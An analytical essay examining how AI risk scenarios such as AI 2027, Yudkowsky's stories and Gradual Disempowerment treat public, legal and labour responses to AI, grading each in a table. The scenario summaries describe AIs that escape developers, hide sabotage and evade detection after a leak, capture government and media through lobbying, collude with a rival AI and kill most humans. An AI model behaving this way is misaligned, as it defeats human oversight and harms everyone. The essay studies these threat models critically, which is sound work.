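# What AI risk scenarios leave out about society's response

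## What does it mean for a scenario to leave out society's response?

An AI risk scenario is a dated, causal story of how AI could develop. People write these stories to inform or to warn, and they have become a common way of arguing about whether advanced AI will end in catastrophe. Unlike a bare probability, a story commits its author to an order of events, so a reader can ask at each step whether the people in it would really behave that way. Many well-known scenarios cover the machines, the companies building them and the governments competing over them in detail, but include little about voters, courts, unions and regulators. If those people would act, and act usefully, leaving them out makes catastrophe look likelier than it is. If their action would fail, the omission makes little difference, and if it would do harm, the story may be too optimistic.

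Scenarios fall into three overlapping families. In a takeover scenario, AI systems gain lasting control against human wishes. In the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Barak (2026) summarises in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, an AI called Sable escapes its developer and creates a virus, so that people desperate for a cure hand it computing power and physical resources. In a race scenario, rival companies or states cut back on safety to stay ahead of each other. In *AI 2027*, for example, an American company racing China has each model help to build the next, until one of them deliberately produces a successor that humans cannot trust. A transition scenario describes how economies and governments change as AI takes over work, with or without a sudden takeover. *Systemic Risks*, a chapter from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, gives a small example in which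 recommendation systems shape what people see, which shifts culture and politics, which in turn affects the rules governments pass for AI.

*AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) examined how common this omission is in academic journals. The researchers searched two large databases in September 2024 and found 233 entries on AI and existential risk. After removing duplicates and weak matches, they read 81 papers and checked, among other things, which material, institutional, economic and social conditions each paper discussed on the way to an AI beyond human control. Almost none discussed any. The exceptions included a paper on the physical limits to AI growth and another on the power of large technology companies.

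The finding is suggestive but does not settle much about scenarios. Bareis and his co-authors left out books and blogs, where most of the famous stories appeared, and they note that critics seem to publish outside the journals they searched. Much of what they looked for (chips, investment, server farms) is also a precondition of AI rather than a reaction to it, so a paper can ignore the supply of chips without assuming that parliaments will do nothing.

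### Predictions, warnings and conditional estimates

Whether leaving out society's response is a mistake depends on whether the writer is making a prediction, a warning, or a conditional estimate. A prediction is about what will happen, taking into account whatever people do to prevent it. A warning is about what will happen unless people act. A conditional estimate is a probability that holds only if a stated assumption is true, for example that no government adopts a new policy.

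In *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*, Karnofsky says openly that his takeover story is his default picture "if people pay little attention" to the risks. The story also assumes that powerful AI arrives in a world otherwise much like the present one. Because he assumes inattention, it would be unfair to criticize him for failing to foresee that people would pay attention. That objection applies more strongly to *AI 2027*, because its authors Scott Alexander and Daniel Kokotajlo presented it in Dwarkesh Podcast's *2027 Intelligence Explosion* as "trying to forecast the next few years of AI progress".

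Confusing warnings with predictions makes forecasters look gloomier than they are. Suppose a mechanic tells a customer that her brakes will fail before winter, so she replaces them and they do not fail. The mechanic's statement was wrong as a prediction but right as a warning. To use invented numbers, suppose worn brakes fail by winter in 80% of cars whose owners do nothing and 2% of cars whose owners replace them, and four in five owners replace them after hearing the 80% figure. Then about 18% of the cars fail (a fifth of 80% plus four fifths of 2%). Anyone comparing that result with the mechanic's 80% would think he was far too pessimistic, although his figure was exactly right for owners who do nothing.

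### Sleepwalk bias

The philosopher Stefan Schubert thinks people routinely make this sort of error when they think about future disasters. In *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*, Schubert (2016) used the term "sleepwalk bias" for the tendency to underestimate how much people will do to avoid a disaster they can foresee. His examples include Marx's expectation that the ruling classes would do nothing to avert revolution, forecasts of environmental collapse, and the Y2K computer bug. He argued that in most of these cases catastrophe was possible, and that people prevented it through determined work.

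He proposed two causes. The first is cognitive, in that extending a trend line is easier than working out how people will react to the trend. The second is that people switch between predictions and warnings without noticing. Schubert added that this switching may be useful. Everybody expects somebody to do something, so a warning about what will happen if nobody acts seems unrealistic and prompts few people to act. A flat prediction of disaster prompts more of them, and their response then makes the prediction false. People may make such predictions for that reason.

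*Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating*, an essay that builds on Schubert's post, applies this to climate science. Scientists tend to sound more alarmed in the popular media than in their papers. The essay's explanation is that a forecast that accounted for society's countermeasures might reduce the worry that drives them. It proposes publishing two figures, one that assumes society doesn't respond and one that assumes it does.

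A commenter on the essay replied that there is usually also a single honest figure, meaning one that comes true when it is announced. Suppose the share of owners who act on the brake warning always equals the figure they hear. If the mechanic announces 80%, about 18% of the brakes fail, and if he announces 10%, about 72% fail. The honest figure lies between the two, at about 45%. The commenter argued that such a figure exists whenever the outcome varies continuously with the forecast. A forecast can therefore be accurate even when it changes the outcome. But more brakes fail when the mechanic announces 45% than when he announces 80%, so well-meaning forecasters have a standing reason to overstate.

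When a reader compared Schubert's claim to the cartoonist Scott Adams's "law" that humanity always finds a way round a slow disaster it can see coming, Schubert said that it was only *pro tanto*, meaning that it is a reason to worry less but stronger considerations could outweigh it. He allowed that people who study existential risk may have already overcome the bias, or even overcorrected for it. He also thought it would be dangerous to relax because of the argument, since optimistic predictions can be self-defeating too.

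After reading the first comments he added a list of circumstances in which real sleepwalking is more likely:

- the catastrophe arrives too fast for anyone to react
- it is uncertain, or hard for the relevant people to observe
- it is visible but not salient enough, especially to voters, to displace nearer concerns
- conflict or free-riding stands in the way of action
- the problem turns out to be technically harder than people thought

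Schubert named advanced AI as a possible case of the second. Many takeover scenarios meet the first two by construction, because the AI hides its aims and then improves very quickly. His argument is therefore weakest against the most frightening scenarios and stronger against transition scenarios, in which the people harmed can see the harm unfold over years. Barak applies similar reasoning to the fear that AI will create a permanent underclass. He thinks that as long as democracy survives, widespread economic pain would force the government to respond. But he also observes that legislatures and courts have adapted to AI much more slowly than the executive branch has. Voters may see the problem clearly and still lack institutions that can act in time.

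The evidence for the bias is thin. One commenter pointed out that testing it would take a representative sample of predictions and warnings, along with their outcomes, which is hard to gather. Without such a sample, people can pick examples that suit their view. Other readers offered the First World War, the sinking of the *Titanic* and the financial crisis of 2008 as counterexamples. Schubert fairly replied that a disaster people failed to prevent is a counterexample only if observers had wrongly predicted that somebody would step in.

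His own examples need the same care, because a disaster that didn't happen supports him only if human action stopped it. The philosopher Toby Ord makes this distinction for climate change. Policy reduced the risk by lowering emissions below their earlier course, whereas evidence that temperatures respond less to emissions than scientists feared means the risk was smaller all along. Sleepwalk bias is a plausible hypothesis with some good illustrations, but nobody in that discussion had measured it.

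### The charge against AI risk stories

Schubert asked whether people who worry about AI share the bias. Seven years later, Matthew Barnett, who writes on AI forecasting, answered that they do. In *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* (2023), he argued that many AI risk stories rest on "the assumption of an inattentive humanity", usually without stating it. He connected this assumption to an older picture of how AI would arrive. In a 2011 debate, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-author of the Sable story, described a small team in a basement whose program learns to rewrite itself. He expected the explosive phase to last weeks or hours. Society would have nothing to react to until the end of such a scenario.

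The assumption also appears in slower stories, where it is harder to defend. Barnett's main example was Hobbhahn's *The next decades might be wild* (2022). In it, a malicious actor uses AI to make a virus that kills about a thousand people, one model tries to found a cult to free itself, and another hacks a large cluster of computer chips. People are concerned, and then the news fades as it does after an oil spill. Schubert had objected at the time that the public understands oil spills, whereas this harm would come from a new and poorly understood technology that grows more powerful every year. Hobbhahn framed his story as conditional on a timeline for AI progress, and he expected that the public would quickly forget such incidents if that timeline held.

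Barnett gave three reasons for expecting society to act:

1. People think ahead, and they often (though not always) take the advice of well-informed experts.
2. AI abilities will grow continuously and noticeably over years, which leaves time to demonstrate failures and study them.
3. Not being killed by AI is a natural thing for people to care about.

As evidence, he listed events from 2023, including President Biden's executive order on AI safety, the British AI safety summit, hearings in Congress, and a public statement by leading scientists about the risk of extinction. All of these happened while AI was still fairly harmless. He estimated a 60 to 90% chance that before 2035 the United States would adopt safety rules with sensible requirements for detecting deception in the most powerful models.

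The argument depends mostly on the second reason. If abilities jump, or if a model conceals them, the first and third reasons give people a motive to respond but no opportunity. AIhub's *Top AI ethics and policy issues of 2025* (2026) also records that President Trump overturned the executive order, which was the leading piece of evidence. That does not refute a forecast about 2035, but it does count against Barnett's expectation that rules would grow stricter as the technology advanced, because governments can also withdraw a response.

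Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who disagrees with Yudkowsky on many points, sides with the pessimists here. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he calls it "wishful thinking" to answer a story of doom by saying that we would not let it happen. In 2019 he gave even odds that humanity would rise to a novel problem with very large stakes, and COVID lowered his confidence. *Always Account for Adaptation*, an essay on forecasting, draws nearly the opposite lesson from the pandemic. It argues that society did respond, contrary to early predictions, though late and clumsily, and that for most people the response defined the period more than the disease did.

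These readings are compatible, because Christiano is asking whether the response was good enough and the essay is about whether there was one at all. Barnett also separates the two questions. He worries more that governments will regulate AI hastily and badly than that they will ignore it. Christiano expects governments to react strongly if an AI developer tried to take over the world in secret, and he thinks Yudkowsky underestimates that reaction. Anyone who faults a scenario for its treatment of society therefore has to look at what the response changes as well as whether it appears.

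### Kinds of response and how scenarios treat them

A social or institutional response is something that people and organisations outside the AI developers' control do because of AI. Dissent by the developers' own staff also counts, but a company's repairs to its product do not. In Karnofsky's story, the companies react to every bad incident by training their models against it, which teaches the models to avoid getting caught. No outside institution has done anything yet.

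Public opposition includes protests, boycotts, campaigns and votes. It may have little to do with fears of takeover. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, for example, describes a frustration with AI executives that is wider than the safety community seems to realise. Law includes statutes, regulations, court rulings and government orders. Norms are shared expectations about which uses of AI are acceptable, and people uphold them through disapproval or professional codes, without needing a court. Labour organising means strikes, union contracts and collective refusals to do certain work.

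Friction is the fifth kind, and it fits the definition least well. It is ordinary delay that nobody intends as resistance, such as waiting for a permit, a procurement decision, retrained staff or a power supply. It belongs with the others because it can also provide more time, and because a scenario that omits it will have events happen too quickly. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* bases its picture of AI progress largely on such "speed limits" at each stage from invention to widespread use.

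A scenario can treat each of the five in one of four ways. For example, a story might have an AI agent shut down a regional power grid for two days. This is a warning incident, a visible failure short of catastrophe that could prompt action.

- Absent: the next chapter opens with a stronger model, and nobody outside the company has reacted.
- Present without effect: the legislature holds angry hearings, and the stronger model appears on the same date with the same flaws.
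- Present and protective: a new law delays the model by six months, and in that time outside testers find the flaw.
- Present and backfiring: the new law drives the work into a secret government site, where fewer people can check it and the flaw survives.

The second grade is easy to confuse with the third, since an author can describe at length hearings and demonstrations that change nothing. A simple test is to delete the response and see whether anything later in the story has to change. In Hobbhahn's account of the virus and the cult, nothing does, so public concern there is present without effect. The grade doesn't measure whether the story is realistic, and a scenario in which the hearings achieve nothing may turn out to be correct. The grade also doesn't depend on what the people responding intended. A law written to make AI safer is backfiring if it raises the chance of catastrophe.

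## What do takeover and race scenarios say society does?

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) gives the public, Congress and foreign governments a larger role than most takeover stories do, so it is a good scenario to grade first. Its stated goal, according to its website, is "predictive accuracy". Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote each period by asking what would happen next, and they drew on about 25 tabletop exercises (role-played simulations) and feedback from more than 100 people. In the story, an American company called OpenBrain builds the models Agent-1 to Agent-5, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent, is usually a few months behind.

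### From the protest to the leak

The first public response comes in late 2026, when AI has started to take jobs and 10,000 people protest in Washington. The protest gets half a sentence. No politician reacts to it, and the next chapter opens with OpenBrain training Agent-2, as it would have done anyway. By the deletion test, the protest is present without effect. So is the Pentagon's procurement process, which delays its use of OpenBrain's models in the same chapter but doesn't slow the company's research, which drives the story.

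Congress and the courts stop being a check on OpenBrain early in the scenario. In February 2027 OpenBrain briefs the government on Agent-2 because it wants to stay on good terms with the executive branch, "basically the only actor that can stop them now". A footnote explains that Congress and the courts are too slow, too divided or too deferential to the president, and too far out of the loop. The scenario adds little to this later, which is thin support for such an important assumption. Another safeguard fails because it covers only external deployment. OpenBrain has agreed to share its models with Britain's AISI, a government body that tests AI, before deploying them externally, so British officials know nothing about the models that OpenBrain keeps for itself.

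In July 2027 OpenBrain's American competitors, who are falling behind, push for immediate regulation to slow it down, but they are too late because the president is already on OpenBrain's side. The company then releases a cheap version of Agent-3 that outperforms its typical employee. The public dislikes it, and OpenBrain's net approval is minus 35% (25% approve and 60% disapprove). In August the White House offers job training and unemployment insurance to placate voters, and then concentrates on beating China. Without the bad polling, the scenario might not include the job programmes, but the race would be the same.

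The largest response comes in October, when the *New York Times* publishes a leaked OpenBrain memo with evidence that Agent-4 is working against its developers. The leak happens even though, earlier in the year, OpenBrain had sidelined or fired staff who sympathised with AI safety, for fear that they would talk to outsiders. Congress issues subpoenas. Many legislators call stopping AI their top priority, and 20% of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem. European leaders accuse the United States of "creating rogue AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what people can) and hold summits to demand a pause. India, Israel, Russia and China join them.

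The White House was already nervous about misalignment, job losses and OpenBrain's growing power. After the leak, it sets up an Oversight Committee of government officials and company leaders, which must decide whether to keep using Agent-4. Without the leak, there would probably be no committee or vote.

The White House also considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive, but it backs down after "intense employee protests". This is the only time in the scenario that workers act together and succeed, and they do so to protect the company's leadership from outside control.

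### The two votes

In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue, and the subpoenas don't come up again. OpenBrain makes quick fixes that remove the warning signs but leave the problem. Agent-4 becomes more careful so as not to prove its critics right, so the outcry may have made the AI slightly harder to catch.

In November China offers unprecedented concessions in exchange for a treaty to pause, and most Americans support negotiating. OpenBrain's leaders ask the president why he would stop while winning, and he agrees with them, so public support for talks again has no effect. By December Agent-5 is advising senior officials for hours a day. A few people with access refuse on principle to use it, but rivals who do use it outcompete them, so a norm against relying on AI also fails.

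In the race ending of AI 2027, AI is displacing workers in large numbers by mid-2028, and they are content. Copies of Agent-5 inside the government manage the transition so well that people are "happy to be replaced", and politicians who take its advice are unusually generous. The scenario includes no unions or strikes. In 2030 robot factories start to spread into the places where people live. AI 2027 acknowledges that this would have met resistance earlier, but by then the AI controls government and media, and it kills almost everyone that year.

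The slowdown ending starts from the same leak, but the same committee now votes 6–4 the other way. Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute the vote to "immense public pressure" and the members' own fears of misalignment. OpenBrain cuts the link that lets copies of Agent-4 coordinate and brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, having previously had about ten of its own. They catch Agent-4 lying, shut it down, and build replacements whose reasoning people can read. This ending depends on the leak and the backlash, so both are protective here. They work by putting pressure on a small executive body that can give the company orders, without any statute or court ruling.

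Public pressure can't be the whole explanation, though, because the race ending has just as much of it. The protest, the polling, the leak and the subpoenas all happen before the story splits into two endings. The only difference is that two committee members change sides in the other ending, and the authors don't explain what persuaded them. They wrote that ending second, to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises. It illustrates how backlash could change the outcome, but not how often it would.

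The government does more after the vote. Congress gives displaced workers some money, as it did during COVID. The president uses the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the government powers over private industry, to shut down the most advanced projects of five competing companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. A footnote explains that this is legally possible because the companies' leaders cooperate, accept token payments and file no lawsuits.

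Courts influence events only once. Before the 2028 election, the committee decides to give both major parties equal access to an AI that would be the world's best campaign adviser. Some members act on principle. Others worry that a colleague would blow the whistle, and the committee expects that Congress, the public and the courts would react badly if it chose the winner. Nobody sues, but the expected reaction helps keep the election fair, so it counts as protective. Public opinion also helps bring about a treaty with China that summer. By then, however, OpenBrain has released a model with secret instructions to improve how people feel about AI, and the public's enthusiasm is partly a result of that.

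### Other takeover and race stories

Older stories leave out much more. Yudkowsky's basement picture from 2011 includes no societal response of any kind. His 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* argues instead that people would fail to act even with evidence in front of them. The *October 2017 Newsletter* from MIRI, the research institute he co-founded, quotes his prediction that people will wait "until it's too late to help much, in the best case".

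Yudkowsky's argument starts from an experiment in which smoke drifts into a room where students are sitting. A student alone responds 75% of the time, but students in groups respond much less often, because each sees the others staying calm and fears looking foolish. He says a fire alarm helps mainly by making it socially acceptable to leave, and he argues that AI will have no equivalent. Leading scientists had described what would convince them that AGI was close, such as seeing how to build it with existing tools. Signs like that would appear only when somebody was about to build it.

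Part of this thesis now looks wrong, since people can evidently say in public that it is time to act without looking foolish. On July 28, 2026, over a thousand employees of the top AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both officially endorsed the message. Yudkowsky's further claim, that effective action will come too late, is still open.

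*What Failure Looks Like* (Paul Christiano, 2019) includes a public response. AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure, such as profits or reported crime, and these gradually diverge from what people want. Many people sense that something has gone wrong, and populists push for reform but don't know what to aim at. Some countries slow AI down, and they fall behind economically and militarily. Christiano also thought that society might not manage a serious response without a clear warning incident, and that if people are good at fixing small failures, they might never see a medium-sized one. Response in his story is present without effect, but he gives a reason for each failure, which is more than most authors do. Hobbhahn's 2022 story, in which the public soon forgets incidents, gets the same grade, but Hobbhahn argues for it less.

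In *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner expected a forceful response to AI, almost entirely from the national security state. He predicted that officials would start taking AI seriously as suddenly as they had COVID in early 2020, and that the US government would take over the leading project by about 2027 or 2028. He thought this would be protective because only a government could keep the models from Chinese spies and keep a lead large enough to use some of it for safety work. Readers who worry more about a race than about spying could conclude that the same project would backfire. He treated permits, environmental reviews and electricity supply as obstacles for the government to overcome.

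Sable, the AI in Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, works in secret, so nobody in the story opposes it. People make their position worse by giving it computing power, but they are responding to a disease that they don't know an AI caused. Yudkowsky and Soares think a response could work if it came early enough. Outside the story, they call for an international agreement to stop anyone from building superintelligence.

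The table gives the grades. It lists the leak in *AI 2027* under norms because one employee acted alone to uphold a standard of conduct. The row for Hobbhahn covers only the reaction to the incidents he describes.

| Scenario | Public opposition | Law and government | Norms | Labour organising | Friction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, race ending | Without effect | Without effect | Without effect | Possibly backfiring (staff protect the chief executive) | Without effect |
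| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | Protective | Protective (mostly by executive order) | Protective (the leak) | Without effect | Without effect |
| Yudkowsky, basement project (2011) | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Yudkowsky, "no fire alarm" (2017) | Absent until too late | Absent until too late | Backfiring (fear of looking foolish) | Absent | Absent |
| Christiano (2019) | Without effect | Without effect (countries that slow down fall behind) | Absent | Absent | Absent |
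| Hobbhahn (2022) | Without effect | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Aschenbrenner (2024) | Nearly absent | Protective, in his view | Absent | Absent | Without effect |
| Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) | Absent | Absent (the response to the plague backfires) | Absent | Absent | Absent |

These grades involve judgement, and the grading puts short works at a disadvantage. Christiano wrote only a few pages, about how AI systems go wrong, so there is no reason to expect him to cover trade unions. The empty labour column is more surprising for *AI 2027*, which is long enough to include the Pentagon's contracting rules and discusses AI replacing workers at length.

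### Speed and secrecy

There are reasons to give society so little influence in these scenarios, and the most important is speed. In *AI 2027*, the public first hears of Agent-4 in October 2027, and *AI 2027* describes December as probably the last month in which humans had a plausible chance of keeping control. Congress rarely passes a major law in two months, and a contested lawsuit usually takes much longer.

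Whether this excuse works depends on a number that the authors admit is very uncertain. During 2027 their AIs go from mostly doing a research engineer's job to outperforming all humans at everything. Kokotajlo and colleagues consider it plausible that this would happen up to about five times slower or faster. Five times faster would be about ten weeks, and a congressional committee might barely manage a hearing. Five times slower would be five years. Starting in January 2027, Americans would vote in two federal elections, in 2028 and 2030, before the process finished, and the footnote about Congress being too slow would no longer be much of an explanation. (How speed changes the probability of catastrophe is a question for later.)

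A later start to the fast period would give people more years of experience with weaker AI and more time to organise, even if the period itself was just as short. AI 2027 added a note in November 2025 explaining that 2027 had been its authors' single most likely year for AGI, and that their median dates were somewhat later.

Speed also affects some institutions much more than others. In the slowdown ending, the committee acts within weeks of the leak because its members only have to vote. A fast intelligence explosion leaves too little time for legislators and judges, who need months or years, but anyone who can give an order immediately can still act. If an intelligence explosion would be that fast, the useful preparation would be to decide who can give that order and what evidence should trigger it.

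Secrecy is a weaker reason, at least when it depends on people keeping quiet. Early in 2027, the group approved to know what Agent-2 can do includes about 200 OpenBrain researchers and 50 officials, and Chinese spies are in the group too. AI 2027 has an insider break the secrecy in October. The public also doesn't need secret information to object to losing jobs. It already disapproves strongly in July, based on a product that anyone can buy.

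Concealment by the AI itself is harder to answer. The memo exists only because an older model and some internal tests caught Agent-4 sabotaging research. AI 2027 calls it "very plausible" that nobody would have caught it. There would then have been nothing to leak, and no argument over misalignment in Congress or anywhere else. Some real warning incidents have come to light while people are still in control. Choussat and Khoja describe the July 2026 petition as following months of cybersecurity scares and the companies' own loss-of-control incidents. But these incidents are poor evidence about a much more capable system that is trying to hide.

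### Rivalry with China

At each decision in *AI 2027*, somebody points out that DeepCent is close behind, and that person usually gets their way. The two sides are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which both would be safer if both slowed down, but each fears being the only one to do it.

The scenario's plot doesn't quite fit this, however. China wants an agreement throughout the second half of 2027. Its overtures lead nowhere in August, it joins the calls for a pause in October, and it makes its large offer in November. The American president turns that offer down because he thinks he is winning. Rivalry defeats the public in this story because of one government's choice, and a different president, or the same president under more pressure, could have chosen differently. Either would still have needed a way to check that China was complying. In the slowdown ending, both countries have been developing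 ways to verify a deal, and the scenario calls the main problem "not technical but political".

Choussat and Khoja, who work at the Center for AI Safety, criticise the claim that an international slowdown is currently unworkable. They note that even some groups that favour a slowdown accept this claim, on the grounds that the United States could not make sure China was slowing down too. Choussat and Khoja think what is lacking is political will. The *AI 2027* team is less optimistic about the technology for verifying an agreement. While planning a later scenario in which the two countries would agree to a pause, the team realised that much of this technology did not exist yet, so they added an earlier crash programme to develop it.

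Events in 2026 support part of the rivalry argument. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes the July petition, in which staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta said "intense competitive pressure" made it impossible for any one lab to slow down alone. Vice President JD Vance, who has read the scenario according to Axios' *First look* (2026), has raised a similar concern about China. When the journalist Ross Douthat asked him in 2025 whether the United States could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, he said he didn't know, because China might not pause too.

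In the scenario, only the companies that are losing ask for regulation, and the leader resists it. But by September 2026, the same pressure had led leading AI executives and researchers to ask governments, rivals and outside institutions to restrain the whole field, as Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd" to anyone who has taken in the stakes. A company gives up little by asking for restraint, and it may be safe to ask when nobody expects the government to agree. Still, a president who hears this request from the leading company is in a different position from the president in the scenario, who hears the opposite.

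### AI influence over politics

The last reason is that the AI itself would manage the politicians. In AI 2027, Agent-5 does ordinary lobbying and office politics, only faster and better than people can, and gives officials useful advice. AI 2027 does not assume that a superintelligence could talk anyone into anything, and it adds that the story would make sense even if Agent-5 were no better at politics than a typical corporate lobbyist.

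The political shift that AI 2027 describes in the autumn of 2027 is hard to believe. In October there is a massive backlash, and many legislators, especially in the opposition party, make stopping AI their top priority. By the December holidays there is "incredible optimism" and politics has become less partisan. New products and rapid economic growth could explain some of the change in mood, but not why the opposition would drop its best issue a year before a presidential election. A typical lobbyist can often get favourable treatment for an unpopular industry while few voters are watching, but not usually when the industry is the biggest story in the country. The race ending covers November 2028 without mentioning the election, although the slowdown ending describes it in some detail.

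The order of events also limits how much AI influence can explain. Agent-5 doesn't exist until November 2027, after the committee has voted. Its influence can explain the quiet of 2028 and 2029, but the failure of the October backlash has to be explained by speed, secrecy and rivalry. OpenBrain's earlier models do flatter users and reassure staff about safety, which is a milder influence than lobbying. That might help explain why the vote was close, but it hardly explains why everyone outside the committee was silent.

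### Buterin's objection

In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects that the leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's ability to defend themselves stays roughly where it is today. *AI 2027* also predicts cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. If medicine has advanced that far, he argues, people should not be helpless against a virus in 2030.

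Buterin's example is the attack that ends the race scenario, in which the AI infects almost everyone with quiet-spreading biological weapons and then triggers them. He estimates that better air filtering and ventilation could cut the transmission of airborne diseases by a factor of 4, tests that immediately tell people they are infected by a factor of 3, and a modest boost to the immune system by a factor of 1.5. Together, these would reduce transmission 18-fold. A person with measles infects very roughly 12 to 18 others in a population with no immunity, so with these defences they would infect at most one, and outbreaks would tend to die out. Routine genetic sequencing of the environment should also detect a new pathogen before it has silently reached the whole world.

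He makes similar arguments about hacking and persuasion. If good bug-finding AI is widely available, developers can fix flaws before they release their software, which eventually favours the defender. People could also have their own loyal AI to help them resist a persuasive one, and it wouldn't have to be as clever as the attacker. Protecting only the politicians, civil servants and programmers who make the key decisions would achieve much of the benefit. The defences needn't be perfect either, because an AI that already holds a powerful position has a lot to lose, and a high chance that its attack would partly fail might deter it from trying.

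Buterin says all this depends on three conditions. Local authorities that the AI doesn't control must run physical security, the AI must be unable to hack everyone's defences at once, and it must not control information so completely that nobody wants to defend themselves. In the race ending, these conditions fail before 2030. The AI has captured the government and the media, and China's AI, the most capable potential defender, has secretly agreed with Agent-5 to cooperate against humans. Physical defences such as air filters are not much use if the people running them take instructions from the AI.

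The story therefore contains an answer to Buterin, but that answer depends on the AI capturing every important institution in 2027 and 2028 without any of them acquiring independent help. This is the least convincing part of the plot, and his objection is strongest there. As he points out, the objection gets stronger if AI develops more slowly. It is weaker if one developer gets far ahead of everyone else, and he agrees that defence is unrealistic in that case. He also admits that his arguments about disease don't cover mosquito-sized killer drones or "mirror life", organisms made from mirror-image versions of life's usual molecules.

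If Buterin is right, one of the grades above may be wrong. In the slowdown ending, the government protects OpenBrain's lead by taking computing power from its competitors, which raises the company's share of the world's AI computing from 20% to 50%. AI 2027 presents this as part of the route to a good outcome. In Buterin's view, it would remove the rivals who could have helped everyone else defend themselves if OpenBrain's AI turned out to be misaligned.

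### Testing policies by writing scenarios

The AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario, also proposes a test for AI policies. Its *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* says that anyone with a policy should try to write a plausible scenario in which that policy makes the world better, asking "what happens next?" at every step. It also recommends checking whether the world in the scenario is in equilibrium, meaning that everyone has already done whatever best serves their interests, given what the others are doing. A treaty that works only because no country looks for a way out would fail this check.

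In one of their examples, Congress has made AI developers strictly liable for the harm they cause, so victims don't have to prove negligence. In the autumn of 2027, OpenBrain has to choose between continuing with Agent-4, which might be misaligned, and shutting it down, which would hand the lead to China. The authors can't see how liability would change that choice, though they allow that it might have prevented some risky products earlier. They would also accept the case for liability from someone who worries mainly about criminals misusing AI, because courts would still exist afterwards to make the company pay.

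The test is useful, but it inherits the assumptions of whichever scenario people run it in. Liability fails partly because, in the background story, courts are already too slow to matter and nobody sues the company. If the transition were five times slower, a large judgment over an earlier product might have changed how the company tested Agent-4, or whether its insurers and investors would tolerate using it. The group behind the test recognises some of this danger. It warns that describing a scenario in detail can make it seem more likely than it is, and that people can become more confident while remaining confused about the parts they skipped. It recommends policies that would work in many different scenarios. The group's later scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, describes planned change and calls for delaying superintelligence to 2040.

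The equilibrium question can also be asked of *AI 2027*. When the president shuts down five companies' most valuable projects in return for token payments, the companies' leaders go along because they get positions in the merged organisation. Their shareholders get nothing comparable and, with billions of dollars at stake, would have reason to sue. In the race ending, an opposition politician could run for president on opposition to a company that 60% of voters dislike. *AI 2027* includes neither the lawsuit nor the campaign. Both might well fail, but by the AI Futures Project's own standard, *AI 2027* should explain why nobody tries.

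## Do scenarios of gradual or planned change treat society better?

In most takeover stories, society fails to stop the AI because events move too fast or happen out of sight. If people lose control in a story that unfolds in public over many years, the author needs a different explanation. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) offer the most developed one in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that institutions look after people largely because they need them, and that AI could end that need.

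### How people could lose their leverage

In this account, companies, governments and individuals keep finding another task that AI does better or more cheaply than a person, and those who refuse to use it fall behind those who do. This doesn't require any AI to plot against anyone or suddenly become much more capable. The paper has no dates or characters, so it is closer to an argument than a story, but it is specific about what goes wrong.

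Kulveit and colleagues think people influence institutions in two ways. One is deliberate, as when they vote, strike or boycott a company. The other comes from being needed as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials. They think the second matters more, and that people overlook it because nobody has ever lived without it. AI could weaken it at several points:

1. **Labour.** About 60% of American GDP goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. If AI replaces workers, they lose wages, and then they lose influence as customers too. A union has little to threaten an employer with if AI can do its members' jobs.
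2. **Taxes.** A government that lives on its citizens' earnings has a reason to educate them and keep them productive. One that lives on the profits of AI companies has less reason. The authors compare it to a "rentier state", which lives on income such as oil revenue and can afford to ignore its people.
3. **Force.** Soldiers and police can refuse orders, or stand aside while others overthrow the government. Automated weapons and surveillance would remove that check, and a government might be able to break up protests before they had any effect.
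4. **Law and votes.** Elections continue, but politicians rely on AI to tell them what laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing ones mean. Taking away civil liberties also costs the government less, because it no longer depends on people's cooperation.

Society could use one institution to repair another, for example by having the government tax AI profits and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this would replace lost wages but make people dependent on a government that no longer needed them. Meanwhile, AI companies would be spending some of their growing wealth on lobbying and persuasion, as tobacco companies did for decades.

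They expect people to try other remedies too, including mandatory human oversight, taxes on AI revenue and social norms against giving AI too much autonomy, but think such limits will probably be "stopgaps". Every limit gives up some of the value AI could produce, so the stricter it is, the more a company gains by evading it. A country that adopts strict limits on its own may also fall behind countries that don't.

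Society's response ends up having no effect in this account, according to the deletion test. But Kulveit and colleagues predict that the response will weaken, and they explain why, so a critic has to show that their explanation is wrong.

Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Oil money may do more to stop democracy from developing than to destroy it where it already exists. But Norway only partly counters the comparison with oil states, because Norwegians still do the country's work and staff its army.

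People have the most power to organise while employers still need them, but the most reason to do so after AI has hurt them. In a simplified model in the paper, wages rise early in automation and collapse before it is complete. People would then feel prosperous while losing their bargaining power.

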